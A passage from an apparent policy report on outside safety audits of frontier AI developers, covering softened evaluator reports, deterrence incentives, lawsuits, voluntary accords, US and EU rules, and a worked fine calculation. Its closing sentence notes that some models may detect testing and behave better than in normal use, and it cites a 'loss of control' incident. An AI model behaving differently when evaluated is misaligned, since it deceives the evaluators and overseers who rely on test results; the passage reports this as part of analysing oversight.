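Evaluators may also soften a report without a formal redaction. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, while standing by their findings. They said they also considered the risk that a report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Such caution may preserve access, but readers cannot tell how much criticism it removed. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic also had a chance to review and edit METR's summary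 of a test of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

### The cost of a bad finding

The agreements are voluntary, and a bad finding brings no automatic fine. When an evaluator reports a fault privately before release, the developer loses little and may avoid a disaster. In the deterrence model's terms, *F* is then below *L*, and the developer has less reason to search for the fault itself. The slaughter plants that relied on inspectors to find dirt faced similar incentives. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, but the incentive exists regardless of its intentions.

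Publication raises *F*, and lawsuits can too. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face hack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A suit like this gives developers a reason to prevent incidents, but it could also discourage them from recording small ones, since their records can become evidence against them.

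The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds little to the penalties firms face. The signatories promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should be done. President Trump called it "morally binding". OpenAI cited the accord when announcing its assessors, so it may have helped bring about the agreements with assessors.

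Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of frontier AI developers, so NPR was too sweeping when it reported soon after the signing that no law required third-party evaluations. The federal FRONTIER Act is a bill and would impose duties only if Congress passed it.

Two California proposals from 2025 show that the details of such laws matter. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That protection would lower *L*, so a developer might do just enough to satisfy the certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Like the Gujarat back-checks, it addressed the problem of auditors whose work nobody examines.

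The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Act does not generally require developers to hire outside evaluators, but an accompanying voluntary code of practice specifies when signatories need independent assessment.

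Whether a 3% fine would deter a developer depends on what it gains by cutting its checks short. Suppose that a developer has yearly revenue of $20 billion, and that skipping some tests would let it release a model a month early. The maximum fine is $600 million. If the developer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying that, the expected fine is

*0.1 × 0.03 × $20 billion = $60 million*

The company's average monthly revenue is about $1.7 billion, or 28 times the fine. The ratio is the same for a larger company, because the fine is proportional to revenue.

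That comparison greatly overstates the gain from an early release. Most of the month's revenue would come from existing models and contracts anyway, and serving customers costs money. If the new model raised revenue by 10% for that month and half of the increase went to running costs, the developer would gain about $83 million, which is more than the expected fine. If it raised revenue by 5%, the gain would be about $42 million, and waiting would be more profitable. But a developer that releases first may win customers who stay for years, which would make an early release worth more than one month's profit.

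In the case with the $83 million gain, raising the chance of the full fine from 10% to 14% would be enough to make waiting worthwhile. Better detection could therefore change the decision without a larger fine, if the Commission were willing to impose the maximum. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine one that refuses. Losing European sales for several months could cost more than the expected fine, much as a power cut-off mattered more to the dirtiest plants in Gujarat than a letter did.

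### Where the comparison with other industries fails

FSIS could sort nearly 200 chicken plants into categories, and a restaurant chain could switch from a plant with a bad result to another supplier. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so customers have fewer alternatives, and evaluators who offend one company may lose a large share of the places where they can work.

Inspectors in other industries also had a standard to apply, such as the *Salmonella* limit for chicken plants or the soot limit in Gujarat. AI assessors often have to decide for themselves what counts as a failure, and OpenAI's four assessors each work on different questions under different terms. Someone who reads all their reports may still be unable to tell whether OpenAI's checks are better than Anthropic's.

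Frontier models and the software around them also change from month to month. A financial auditor's file stays the same after the audit, so a PCAOB inspector can judge it a year later. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. They recommend automated monitoring for the fast-changing parts of a system and periodic visits for slower-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions.

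Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than in ordinary use, a problem that does not arise in poultry inspection.
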